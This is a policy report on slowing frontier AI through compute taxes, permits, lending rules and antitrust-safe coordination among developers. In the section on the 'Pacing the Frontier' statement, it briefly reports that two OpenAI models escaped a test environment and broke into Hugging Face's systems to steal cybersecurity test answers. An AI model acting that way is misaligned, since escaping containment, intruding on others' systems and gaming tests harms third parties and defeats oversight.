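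Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation" in a *Wall Street Journal* interview that Albrecht quotes. The tax would make AI systems more expensive relative to wages, so employers would replace some workers later or not at all, giving workers more time to adjust.

Korinek and Lockwood describe a related argument, made by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, for taxing technology that replaces workers. Such a tax can steer companies toward inventing tools that make workers more productive, which is worthwhile if compensating workers who lose their jobs is costly. It no longer has this effect once human labor has lost most of its economic value. Because the tax targets the use of AI at work, it could also succeed without slowing the most capable models.

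### How long a delay would a tax buy?

The effect on compute depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. With an elasticity of one, buyers spend the same total amount whatever the price, so

compute with the tax = compute without it ÷ (1 + tax rate)

A 50% tax divides compute by 1.5, which cuts it by a third. If compute would otherwise grow 3.5-fold a year, the delay is

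ln 1.5 ÷ ln 3.5 = 0.32 years, or about four months

A constant tax lowers the level of compute once but doesn't change its growth rate, so compute then stays four months behind where it would have been, however long the tax lasts. Capability would probably follow the same pattern, as under the 70/25 rule.

The next table gives results for other tax rates and for an elasticity of two, which means dividing by (1 + tax rate) squared. It gives revenue as a percentage of what buyers would have spent on compute without the tax.

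| Tax rate | Cut in compute (elasticity 1) | Delay | Revenue | Cut in compute (elasticity 2) | Delay | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 9 days | 3% | 6% | 17 days | 3% |
| 50% | 33% | 4 months | 33% | 56% | 8 months | 22% |
| 100% | 50% | 7 months | 50% | 75% | 13 months | 25% |
| 900% | 90% | 22 months | 90% | 99% | 44 months | 9% |

The tax rates in the bills would cause a delay of days. Salinas's tax would be even lighter. An H100-equivalent that draws a kilowatt all year would owe about $88, or 0.3% of the chip's roughly $30,000 price.

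The true elasticity may be above one, in which case companies would spend more on tokens as prices fell. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports this pattern, but models improved over the same period, so spending might have risen anyway.

A bigger uncertainty is supply. The calculation assumes that chipmakers don't lower their prices in response to the tax. If their factories are running at full capacity and buyers are waiting, they might accept a lower profit on each chip and sell just as many. The tax would then raise a lot of money and slow nothing. (A tax in one country could still send chips to buyers elsewhere.)

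### Rising taxes and tradable permits

To slow growth permanently, a tax has to keep rising. Suppose a government wants compute to take twice as long to double, so that it grows about 1.9-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold. With an elasticity of one, the price including tax would have to rise 1.9-fold every year relative to the untaxed price. The tax would be 87% after one year, 250% after two and almost 2,200% after five. A legislature seems unlikely to keep to that schedule.

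If the tax applied to purchases, companies would also rush to buy chips before each increase. An annual charge on every chip in use would avoid this. Casar's rate rises with unemployment, so it could stay at its minimum even while AI capability grew quickly.

A charge fixed in dollars per unit of compute would rise as a percentage of the price, because a dollar buys about 30% more compute each year. A charge equal to 50% of today's price would equal 186% of the price in five years. Even then, compute would be only about ten months behind where it would have been without the charge.

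Tradable permits fix the quantity of compute and let the market set the price, so the government wouldn't need to guess how strongly demand responds to price. For example, it could issue permits to run 20 million H100-equivalents in the first year and 37 million in the second. Companies would buy and sell the permits, but the compute covered by them could not grow any faster, however much companies were willing to pay.

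Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a permit system based on emissions trading. They want to reduce emissions and help universities and small companies, which could profit by using compute efficiently and selling their spare permits. They describe two common ways of giving permits out for free:

- Under grandfathering, a company gets a fraction of what it used in the past. At 90%, a company that used 100 units gets 90 and has to cut the other 10 or buy permits for them.
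- Under benchmarking, a company's permits depend on its output. If the benchmark were 5 × 10^14 FLOP per query, a company that answered a billion queries would get permits for 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Emissions systems mostly use benchmarking, partly because it gives companies less reason to move abroad. But benchmarking would be the wrong choice for a slowdown, because a company that answered twice as many queries would get twice as many permits, and total compute could keep growing. Grandfathering or an auction would allow a fixed total.

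Frontier developers could still outbid everyone else for permits, just as they could outbid other users for chips under a ban on new ones. A permit system meant to slow the frontier would therefore have to cover development compute separately. Like a tax, it would also reward companies for finding more efficient algorithms. Bornstein and Bedi consider that a benefit, and cite the efficient models that the Chinese company DeepSeek built under US export controls. But it would work against a slowdown, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same permits.

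### Can one tax raise money and slow AI?

Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, argue that the aims of slowing AI and raising revenue conflict. A tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, so one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. They favor taxing income from capital more effectively, since AI's gains are likely to go to the owners of capital.

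The conflict between raising revenue and slowing AI depends on the elasticity. At an elasticity of two, raising the tax rate from 100% to 900% would cut revenue by almost two-thirds, while at an elasticity of one, revenue would keep growing with the rate. People who only want a slowdown don't need the tax to raise much money, so this objection applies mainly to politicians such as Casar who want both revenue and a slowdown.

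Even a small tax could help indirectly by paying for oversight. Colossus 2 would owe about $109 million a year under Salinas's bill if it ran constantly at full power. That is more than the $84 million a year that Fist and colleagues propose for the government's AI testing center, although Salinas would spend the money on other things. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass tax laws through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. That makes a tax easier to enact than most other limits on AI, though the president could still veto it.

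### Who else would pay, and who could avoid it?

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo objects that a compute tax would raise costs for drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). Albrecht bases a similar objection on a standard result in economics, which is that governments should tax final consumption rather than the inputs businesses use, because the extra cost of taxed inputs makes the whole economy less productive.

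That result is about the best way to raise revenue. It doesn't settle whether to tax dangerous development, because Korinek and Lockwood's summary of tax theory separately recommends taxing activities that harm others. The result is still a good reason not to tax all compute. A narrower tax, such as one on training runs above 10^25 FLOP, would spare almost everyone Restrepo is worried about, but Faivre and Cen warn that companies would restructure their work to stay just below such a threshold.

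*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that a US tax would send investment to places like Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates without slowing AI worldwide. One response is to tax AI services sold to Americans, wherever the computers are. Wyden's staff would do this for data centers in space but haven't decided how to treat foreign ones. A tax on sales is harder to escape by moving data centers, but it does little to discourage training anywhere.

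Every version of the tax is hard to measure. Tokens are a poor unit because companies divide text into tokens differently. The AI Daily Brief cites an estimate by David Friedman, a critic of Cuban's levy, that Mandarin text takes two to three times as many tokens as English. A charge per token would therefore tax the same answer at different rates in different languages. Taxing the value of tokens avoids this, but when a company trains models on its own chips, there is no sale price to tax.

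For that case, Wyden's staff suggest calculating a minimum income for each data center from its costs plus a normal profit, and taxing that amount if it is higher than actual receipts. The rule would apply to the largest operators, perhaps those with over $25 billion in data center assets, and to sites that mainly serve very large customers. It would cover compute that a company uses itself, including for training.

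Electricity is even easier to measure, and chips are easy to tax when they leave the factory. But neither electricity meters nor sales records show whether a chip is training a frontier model. A tax on development alone would need much the same audits as the 70/25 rule, and a government that had those audits could limit development directly.

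## Could financial regulators slow the buildout by restricting AI lending?

Financial regulators could make compute more expensive, much as a tax does, by making it harder to borrow money for it. They already have wide powers over banks and insurers. But their usual tools would add little to the cost of a data center, and the companies that own the most compute could most easily do without loans.

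### Where the money comes from

Through 2024, hyperscalers paid for most of their capital spending from operating cash flow, but they are now borrowing more. In Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp puts the capital spending of the five largest at about $380 billion in 2025 and roughly double that in 2026, on course to exceed their operating cash flow. They sold about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue over $305 billion of debt in 2026, according to 中财网's *英国央行警示AI借贷激增加剧全球金融风险* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Bank's latest stability review.

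New debt therefore equaled about 32% of hyperscalers' capital spending in 2025 and about 40% in 2026. Some of it replaces old debt, so hyperscalers probably borrow for a smaller share of new construction. But these figures leave out data centers that hyperscalers lease, whose owners borrow separately.

Hepp divides the outstanding debt as follows. The private credit figure is his own estimate, because nobody publishes a total.

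| Type of debt | Amount | What repays the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' bonds | $520 billion | The company's general income |
| Loans for particular data centers | $250 billion | Rent from the tenant |
| Private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks) | $200 billion | Varies by deal |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion | Income from the underlying assets |
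| Loans secured on chips and other equipment | $35 billion | Customers' payments or, failing that, sale of the equipment |

Many deals use a special-purpose company, which exists only to own certain assets and borrow against them. In June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set one up to raise $35 billion for Anthropic's compute. The company buys chips, leases them to Anthropic, and uses the lease payments to repay its lenders. The debt stays off Anthropic's books. If Anthropic stops paying, the company sells the chips, and Broadcom, which makes them, has promised to pay any debt the sale doesn't cover. $35 billion would buy nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents at $30,000 each, about as many as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

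Hyperscalers use similar arrangements, typically taking a minority stake in the special-purpose company and committing to a long lease. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks, calls this "shadow borrowing". *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the US Federal Reserve counts more than $1 trillion of leases that haven't started at seven large technology companies, and more than $2 trillion of purchase commitments and guarantees. These are maximum amounts spread over many years, so they aren't directly comparable with debt.

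### Warnings, but few rules

Official concern about AI debt grew quickly. In October 2025, the Bank of England warned in a research note that a fall in AI share prices would do more damage if companies moved from spending cash to borrowing (MLex, *More debt financing for AI infrastructure could test financial stability, BOE warns*, 2025). In February 2026, Federal Reserve staff were still more worried about share prices than about technology companies' debt (Ma, *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt*, 2026). By November, the Fed's stability report had a new section on data center debt. Of the 23 market contacts the Fed surveyed, 87% named AI as a major risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May.

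The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from large economies, also began to flag hidden AI debt in early 2026, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). But The New Arab reported that in April the IMF expected a pullback in AI investment to have a modest effect on overall stability.

None of these warnings came with a binding limit on AI loans. The IMF, the BIS and the Financial Stability Board can't impose one on a bank. The Bank of England can, but it plans to lower capital requirements for some domestic banks. It is also paying close attention to whether the financial system could withstand a loss of confidence in AI. The vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB) has called for new rules on lending by non-banks so that Europe can safely have more of it, according to Morningstar's *ECB Urges Overhauls to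 Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt* (2026).

No central bank or financial stability body has proposed lending rules as a way to slow AI, though one ECB official, Cornelia Holthausen, has warned that rapid advances in the technology threaten financial stability (Central Banking, *AI may be going too far, too fast*, 2026). The AI Now Institute wants tighter control of AI finance and a moratorium on new data centers, mainly on grounds of public welfare and corporate power. The idea of using credit rules to slow frontier AI therefore has no prominent sponsor, and its likely effects have to be inferred from how those rules work.

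### What a higher risk weight would cost

Banks have to fund part of each loan with shareholders' money, or equity, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Regulators set the amount using a risk weight, which is higher for riskier loans:

required equity = loan × risk weight × capital requirement

Take a $1 billion loan and a capital requirement of 10%. If regulators raised the risk weight for AI data centers from 100% to 150%, the bank's costs would change as follows:

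- Equity needed at 100%: $1 billion × 1.0 × 0.10 = $100 million
- Equity needed at 150%: $1 billion × 1.5 × 0.10 = $150 million
- Extra equity: $50 million, or 5% of the loan
- Extra cost, if equity costs ten percentage points more a year than debt: $5 million a year, or 0.5% of the loan

If the bank passed all of this on, a borrower who now pays 7% would pay 7.5%. Suppose that borrower expects a data center to earn 15% of its cost each year and borrows 70% of that cost. The shareholders' annual return would fall from about 34% to 32.5%. The higher rate would add 0.35% of the project's cost to its annual expenses, so it would stop only projects with an expected annual profit smaller than that. Forecasts of what AI projects will earn differ by far more.

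The effect on the price of compute would also be small. On a $30,000 chip bought entirely with a bank loan, half a point of interest is $150 a year. The chip earns about $17,500 a year if it rents for $2 an hour around the clock, so the rent would have to rise by 0.9% to cover the extra interest. That is like a tax of about 1% on compute, which would delay the growth of compute by less than three days if buyers kept their total spending the same.

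Even an extreme risk weight would cause little delay through price alone. At a risk weight of 1,000%, the bank would have to fund the whole loan with equity, and the interest rate would rise by nine percentage points. That would raise the chip's rent by about 15% and cause a six-week delay. But the bank would probably stop making such loans, and the borrower would look for another lender.

### Limits on amounts

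Rules that limit how much someone can borrow could have more effect than rules that raise the interest rate. A loan-to-value limit, for example, caps a loan at a percentage of what the collateral is worth. Chips are awkward collateral because they lose value quickly and, as Hepp points out, nobody yet knows what a used one will sell for. The table is based on the assumption that used chips get cheaper at the same rate as new compute, with a dollar buying 30% more compute each year.

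| Age of chip | Value | Largest loan at 80% | Largest loan at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | $30,000 | $24,000 | $15,000 |
| 1 year | $23,100 | $18,500 | $11,500 |
| 2 years | $17,800 | $14,200 | $8,900 |
| 3 years | $13,700 | $10,900 | $6,800 |

The owner of 100,000 new chips would need $600 million of its own money with an 80% limit and $1.5 billion with a 50% limit. A startup might not be able to raise the extra $900 million, but that is only about 0.1% of what the hyperscalers are spending this year. The rule would also have to disregard guarantees like Broadcom's, or lenders could argue that they were relying on the guarantor's credit rather than the value of the chips. Disregarding them makes financial sense because Broadcom would have to pay just when demand for its own chips had collapsed.

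Regulators could also limit how much a bank lends to one borrower. Under a limit of a quarter of capital, a bank with $200 billion of capital could lend one borrower at most $50 billion. But a developer could lease chips from ten special-purpose companies, each legally a separate borrower with its own $50 billion limit. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, describes this kind of problem as "Different deals, same customer." An effective limit would apply to the total of all loans that ultimately depend on the same company's payments.

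A stricter version would cap a bank's total lending to the AI sector. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, related investment vehicles and utilities. Regulators would have to decide how much of this counts as AI lending, since a loan to a utility, for example, may pay for a power line that serves both a data center and a town.

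Insurers buy much of the debt that banks don't hold. Regulators could make them hold more capital against AI debt, which would work much like a higher risk weight. The effect on price would be similarly small, but the rule would reach some of the money behind private credit. In the United States, though, each state regulates insurers separately, so many state regulators would have to act together.

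### Disclosure and bailouts

The AI Now Institute wants every data center project to name its developer, operator, users and financiers, and the parent of any special-purpose company. It also suggests that federal officials use warning letters and subpoenas to examine circular deals, in which, for example, a chipmaker invests in a company that then buys its chips. Nvidia agreed in 2025 to buy up to $6.3 billion of unsold capacity from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. This raises a related concern because the deal made it easier for CoreWeave to borrow against Nvidia's own products.

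Disclosure could slow construction if it revealed that several projects depended on the same financially weak customer. It could also speed construction by reassuring lenders, who charge more when they can't tell where the risk is. The records would more reliably help enforce other limits, because loan documents list the chips a lender can seize and often give their locations.

The institute also wants Congress to make clear that it won't rescue AI companies that fail. Lenders who expect a rescue charge less interest than the risk justifies, so a credible refusal would remove a hidden subsidy. The resulting rise in interest rates would depend on how many lenders now expect a rescue, which nobody has measured. The main difficulty is making the refusal credible, because a government can abandon a promise made in good times when pension funds face losses. The institute argues that a bailout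 has in effect already begun, citing tax breaks and a $1 billion federal loan to restart a nuclear plant that will supply Microsoft's data centers.

Letting a company fail wouldn't remove its compute either. Creditors would sell the chips, and a richer developer might buy them cheaply. Hepp notes that the fiber-optic networks of the late 1990s became essential infrastructure even though many of the financial structures behind them collapsed.

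### Mandates and private lenders

Financial regulators' duty to protect the financial system doesn't extend to setting the pace of a technology. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) describes the committee's main job as finding and reducing systemic risks. The committee must also take account of the government's aims for growth and employment. A regulator that tightened lending to slow AI would invite a legal challenge, unless the legislature had first changed the regulator's mandate.

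A financial regulator could tighten AI lending to protect financial stability and slow AI as a side effect, but often at the wrong time. AI loans look riskiest when the technology disappoints and customers stop paying. When AI is improving quickly and earning a lot, the loans look safest, and a regulator concerned with stability would have reason to relax its rules. That is also when people worried about AI's capabilities would most want a slowdown.

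Lending would also move out of banks, as much of it already has. In Hepp's stress test, severe trouble in the sector causes $60–140 billion of credit losses, which would fall first on private credit funds and their investors. Banks still lend to those funds, as the Chicago Fed points out, so regulators could raise the risk weight on these loans too. That would make private credit more expensive without stopping it. Private credit also has limited capacity. By April 2026, five large managers, including Apollo and Blackstone, had restricted withdrawals from private credit funds because nervous investors wanted their money back.

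### Which developers would lose most?

Lending limits would first affect companies like CoreWeave, which borrow against their chips and have little income apart from renting them out. Developers that depend on borrowed money indirectly would be next. Some of the companies that rent compute to OpenAI and Anthropic can build only if lenders accept the developers' contracts as security. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab can draw on their parent companies' large advertising profits. Tight credit would therefore shift compute toward the hyperscalers, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have to rent more of it from them or sell more shares.

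A complete ban on new borrowing would cut the hyperscalers' 2026 capital spending by $305 billion, to about $455 billion, which is still more than they spent in 2025. The ban would have a larger effect over time, because their spending could grow only as fast as their cash flow. If cash flow grew 20% a year, the compute they could buy would grow about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the time horizon in the growth model from Whitfill and colleagues would double roughly every year and a half.

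A ban on borrowing by the hyperscalers would slow the buildout, but bank and insurance regulators couldn't impose one. Bond funds and pension funds hold much of the hyperscalers' debt, so a ban would have to stop the companies from issuing bonds, which would take a new law. Even then, the companies could fund the buildout by selling shares or cutting dividends.

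## Can AI companies lawfully agree to slow down?

In the United States, AI companies probably can't lawfully bind each other to limit compute or research unless the government requires or authorizes it. But each can slow down on its own, and they can lobby together for rules that would slow them all. In September 2026, the leaders of four large developers publicly endorsed a slower pace, and within a week four of their customers sued.

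### From a conditional offer to a lawsuit

In June 2026, Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, where AI systems design and build their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company as expecting to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

The "Pacing the Frontier" statement followed on July 28. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but they didn't ask any company to slow down yet.

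The statement came shortly after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

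1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

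Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day. Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

Amodei and Altman disagreed about whether the companies should get permission before talking to each other. Amodei wanted the government to mediate the talks, or at least to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed on September 15 that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

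In these public statements, two companies promised to admit evaluators and four leaders supported a slower pace, but nobody announced a cap on chips, training runs or research spending. Amodei wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training, and Altman also distinguished pacing from stopping, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026). The companies may have discussed more specific terms in private.

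### The customers' case

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in northern California on September 18. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of all paying US subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They want an injunction and triple damages.

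The plaintiffs rely on press reports and the executives' statements. They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and they describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". As Stan explains, they treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

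The plaintiffs have to show an agreement, because similar behavior isn't enough. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that make an agreement plausible before a case can proceed. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs here because it shows that three of the companies were talking privately. But agreeing that slower progress would be good is not the same as promising to slow down, and any of the four could speed up without breaking a known commitment.

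Subscribers would also struggle to prove that they had been harmed, because METR's November figures gave no sign of slower progress. To get an injunction, however, they need to show only that harm is threatened.

The latest published accounts of the case date from September, before any ruling. The White House has offered the companies no help. President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's essay, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

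### Why a compute limit resembles a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which has three steps:

- The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition.
- The defendants show that it also has benefits for competition, such as a better product.
- The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

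For a few kinds of agreement, courts skip this analysis and apply the per se rule, which makes the agreement illegal whatever the reasons for it. Price-fixing is the best-known example. Agreements between competitors to limit output also fall under the rule, because scarcity raises prices too.

Suppose four developers each promise to use no more than 500,000 H100-equivalents for capability research. Under the per se rule, a court would ask only whether they had made the promise. Under the rule of reason, it would also ask how the limit affected prices, quality and new products, and whether it had benefits for competition.

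The developers would have a reasonable argument for the rule of reason. Compute is an input, and a limit on research could free chips to serve customers, which would increase output and perhaps lower prices for a while. But developers also compete to have the best model, and the agreement's purpose would be to delay better ones. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the major US carmakers for allegedly agreeing to hold back pollution-control technology. The carmakers settled without admitting anything, so the case set no precedent, but it shows that the government has treated an agreement to slow innovation as an antitrust violation.

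A cap on total chips or new data centers would be harder to defend, because it would also restrict service to customers. The Supreme Court did judge an output limit on televised college football under the rule of reason in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), because sports teams have to agree on some things to hold a contest at all. AI developers can make and sell their models without such cooperation.

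The legal risk depends heavily on how firmly the companies commit themselves. Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. Felstead compares three versions:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little antitrust risk because there is no agreement.
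- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct pact. But one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- If the companies promise each other to pause, a court could treat the promise as an output restriction and find it illegal per se.

The features that make a pause credible also make it easier to prosecute. Each company would want a firm promise from the others, a way to check that they are keeping it, and a penalty for breaking it. A plaintiff could use all three to prove that an agreement existed.

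### Does safety excuse an agreement?

The Supreme Court considered a safety defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code prohibited engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous structures. The Court rejected the argument without deciding whether it was true. Congress had chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, so an association couldn't defend itself by claiming that competition was harmful in its industry.

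Later decisions mostly followed the same approach. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, claiming that insurers who relied on them would deny patients proper care. The Court ruled against the dentists under the rule of reason. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Court noted that it had regularly refused to give agreements special treatment because they served important social goals.

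In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), a case about doctors who refused to work with chiropractors, a federal appeals court said a genuine and reasonable concern for patients could count as a defense, but only if it was the main motive and no less restrictive measure would have been enough. The association still lost, partly because it couldn't show that milder measures would have failed. The decision doesn't bind courts in California.

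Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more charitably because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. The second reason is weak, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer. The scale of the harm is a better reason, but a judge would have to decide how likely a catastrophe is, and experts disagree widely about that.

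Even a company that expected to win might not want to risk a trial. If 10 million subscribers each lost a dollar a month for a year, the damages would be $120 million, or $360 million after tripling, and any one defendant could be liable for all of it. State attorneys general could sue separately, even if federal officials had promised not to.

### Lawful ways to slow down

Companies have several safer options, though the safest do little to slow their rivals.

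| Route | Protection from US antitrust law | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | Strong | Rivals keep going |
| Joint petition to government | Strong for the petition itself | Slows nothing unless government acts |
| Agency review letter | Shows that the agency doesn't plan to sue | Doesn't stop customers or states from suing |
| Exemption passed by Congress | As broad as Congress makes it | Needs a new law, and companies could still refuse to take part |
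| Voluntary agreement supervised by government | A legal defense for conduct within the agreement | Needs the president's support |
| Rules that bind everyone | Strong for conduct the rules require | Needs legal authority, and usually a new law |

**Independent decisions.** A company can stop a training run, leave chips idle or cancel a data center for its own reasons, as OpenAI did when it paused training. But Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company alone would mainly put another in the lead.

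Announcing that a company will slow down if others do is legally riskier than simply slowing down. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose executives had used a call with investors to propose terms for ending a price war. Nobody had accepted the offer, but the FTC treated the invitation itself as an unfair method of competition. Anthropic's June offer was also public and conditional. Its stated purpose was very different, but a careful lawyer would still advise against specifying how much the company would cut if its rivals did the same.

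Competitors can legally lobby together, even for a law that would hurt other companies. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, in a case about railroads that had campaigned for laws against truckers. The July statement asked for government action, so it is probably protected. The protection wouldn't cover a private agreement to slow down while waiting for Congress to act.

**Agency review letters.** Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. In March 2020, the department and the FTC promised to answer requests related to the Covid-19 pandemic within seven days. But a favorable letter states only what the agency currently intends, and the agency can later decide to sue.

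Broader guidance would have the same limits. The two agencies have opened a public inquiry into new guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and some respondents asked them to cover AI safety. Felstead would like the guidelines to explain when a pause might qualify for the rule of reason. Such guidance would help companies discuss safety tests but would protect a cap on compute much less.

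Congress could exempt a specific kind of agreement from antitrust law. Amodei's proposed waiver for safety conversations would be too narrow for a slowdown, because it would let companies discuss a limit but not agree to one. An existing law reduces the legal risk of joint research, but it generally doesn't cover agreements that stop participants from doing other research.

An exemption could expire after two years unless Congress renewed it, and could keep agreements on prices, wages or customers illegal. Felstead supports a narrow mechanism like this but opposes a general exemption for AI companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks until the federal government acts.

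**Supervised agreements.** The Defense Production Act already lets the president set up voluntary agreements among companies to counter a threat to national defense. The attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would work. Companies that follow the agreement have a defense against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

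This is probably the fastest way to authorize a real limit, because it needs no new law. But presidents have used the act to increase production, so using it for a slowdown would be unusual, and opponents would probably challenge it. This route would also need a president who wanted a slowdown.

If a law requires all developers to stop at a certain point, complying with it isn't a conspiracy. A law would also bind companies that refused to join an agreement. The US government has already delayed some models this way. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Nolan reports.

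Amodei increasingly favors legislation. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold and a government power to block dangerous ones. He returned to the subject in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His five principles include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Congress had done little by then. The incoming Democratic majorities may pass a bill, but Trump might oppose it, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

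### European law

A US exemption wouldn't protect the companies in Europe, where they also sell their models. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and specifically mentions those that limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement to slow AI by building fewer data centers could limit all four.

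European law has a rough equivalent of the per se rule. If an agreement is harmful by its nature, officials don't have to prove that it had bad effects. In 2008, the EU's top court applied this rule to a plan by Irish beef processors to cut their industry's capacity by about a quarter. A government task force had recommended the cut, but that didn't make the plan lawful.

In 2021, the European Commission also fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. An agreement between AI developers not to improve their models too quickly would resemble the carmakers' agreement, except that it would be meant to make products safer, whereas the carmakers' made cars dirtier.

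Article 101 does have an exception, which differs from US law in being written into the treaty. An agreement can qualify if it meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- The restrictions are necessary to achieve it.
- Substantial competition remains.

Developers could argue that safer AI is a form of technical progress. The last condition would be harder to meet, because a slowdown among a few cautious companies would achieve little, and one that included every leading developer could eliminate most competition over capability. European courts also allow some restrictions that serve a legitimate public aim, but in 2023 the top court ruled out that defense for agreements that are harmful by nature.

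Companies used to be able to ask the European Commission for an individual exemption. The EU ended that system in 2004, and companies now have to judge for themselves whether their agreements are lawful. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, though that guidance doesn't bind courts, so Constantin's conclusion that Europe has nobody to ask for a waiver is slightly too strong. Fines for an unlawful agreement can reach 10% of a company's worldwide sales.

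### Why companies would be tempted to cheat

Even a lawful agreement might not last. Suppose two companies, A and B, agree to limit research compute. Each can keep to the limit or secretly exceed it. The numbers in the table are made up, and higher is better for the company. The middle column counts only profit. The last column also subtracts two points from both companies for each one that exceeds the limit, to account for the added risk of disaster.

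| What happens | Profit only | Profit and risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the limit | A 6, B 6 | A 6, B 6 |
| Only A exceeds it | A 7, B 0 | A 5, B −2 |
| Only B exceeds it | A 0, B 7 | A −2, B 5 |
| Both exceed it | A 3, B 3 | A −1, B −1 |

If the companies care only about profit, A does better by cheating whatever B does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if B keeps to the limit, and 3 instead of 0 if B cheats. B is in the same position, so both cheat and get 3 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had kept to the limit. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which oil producers with output quotas also face.

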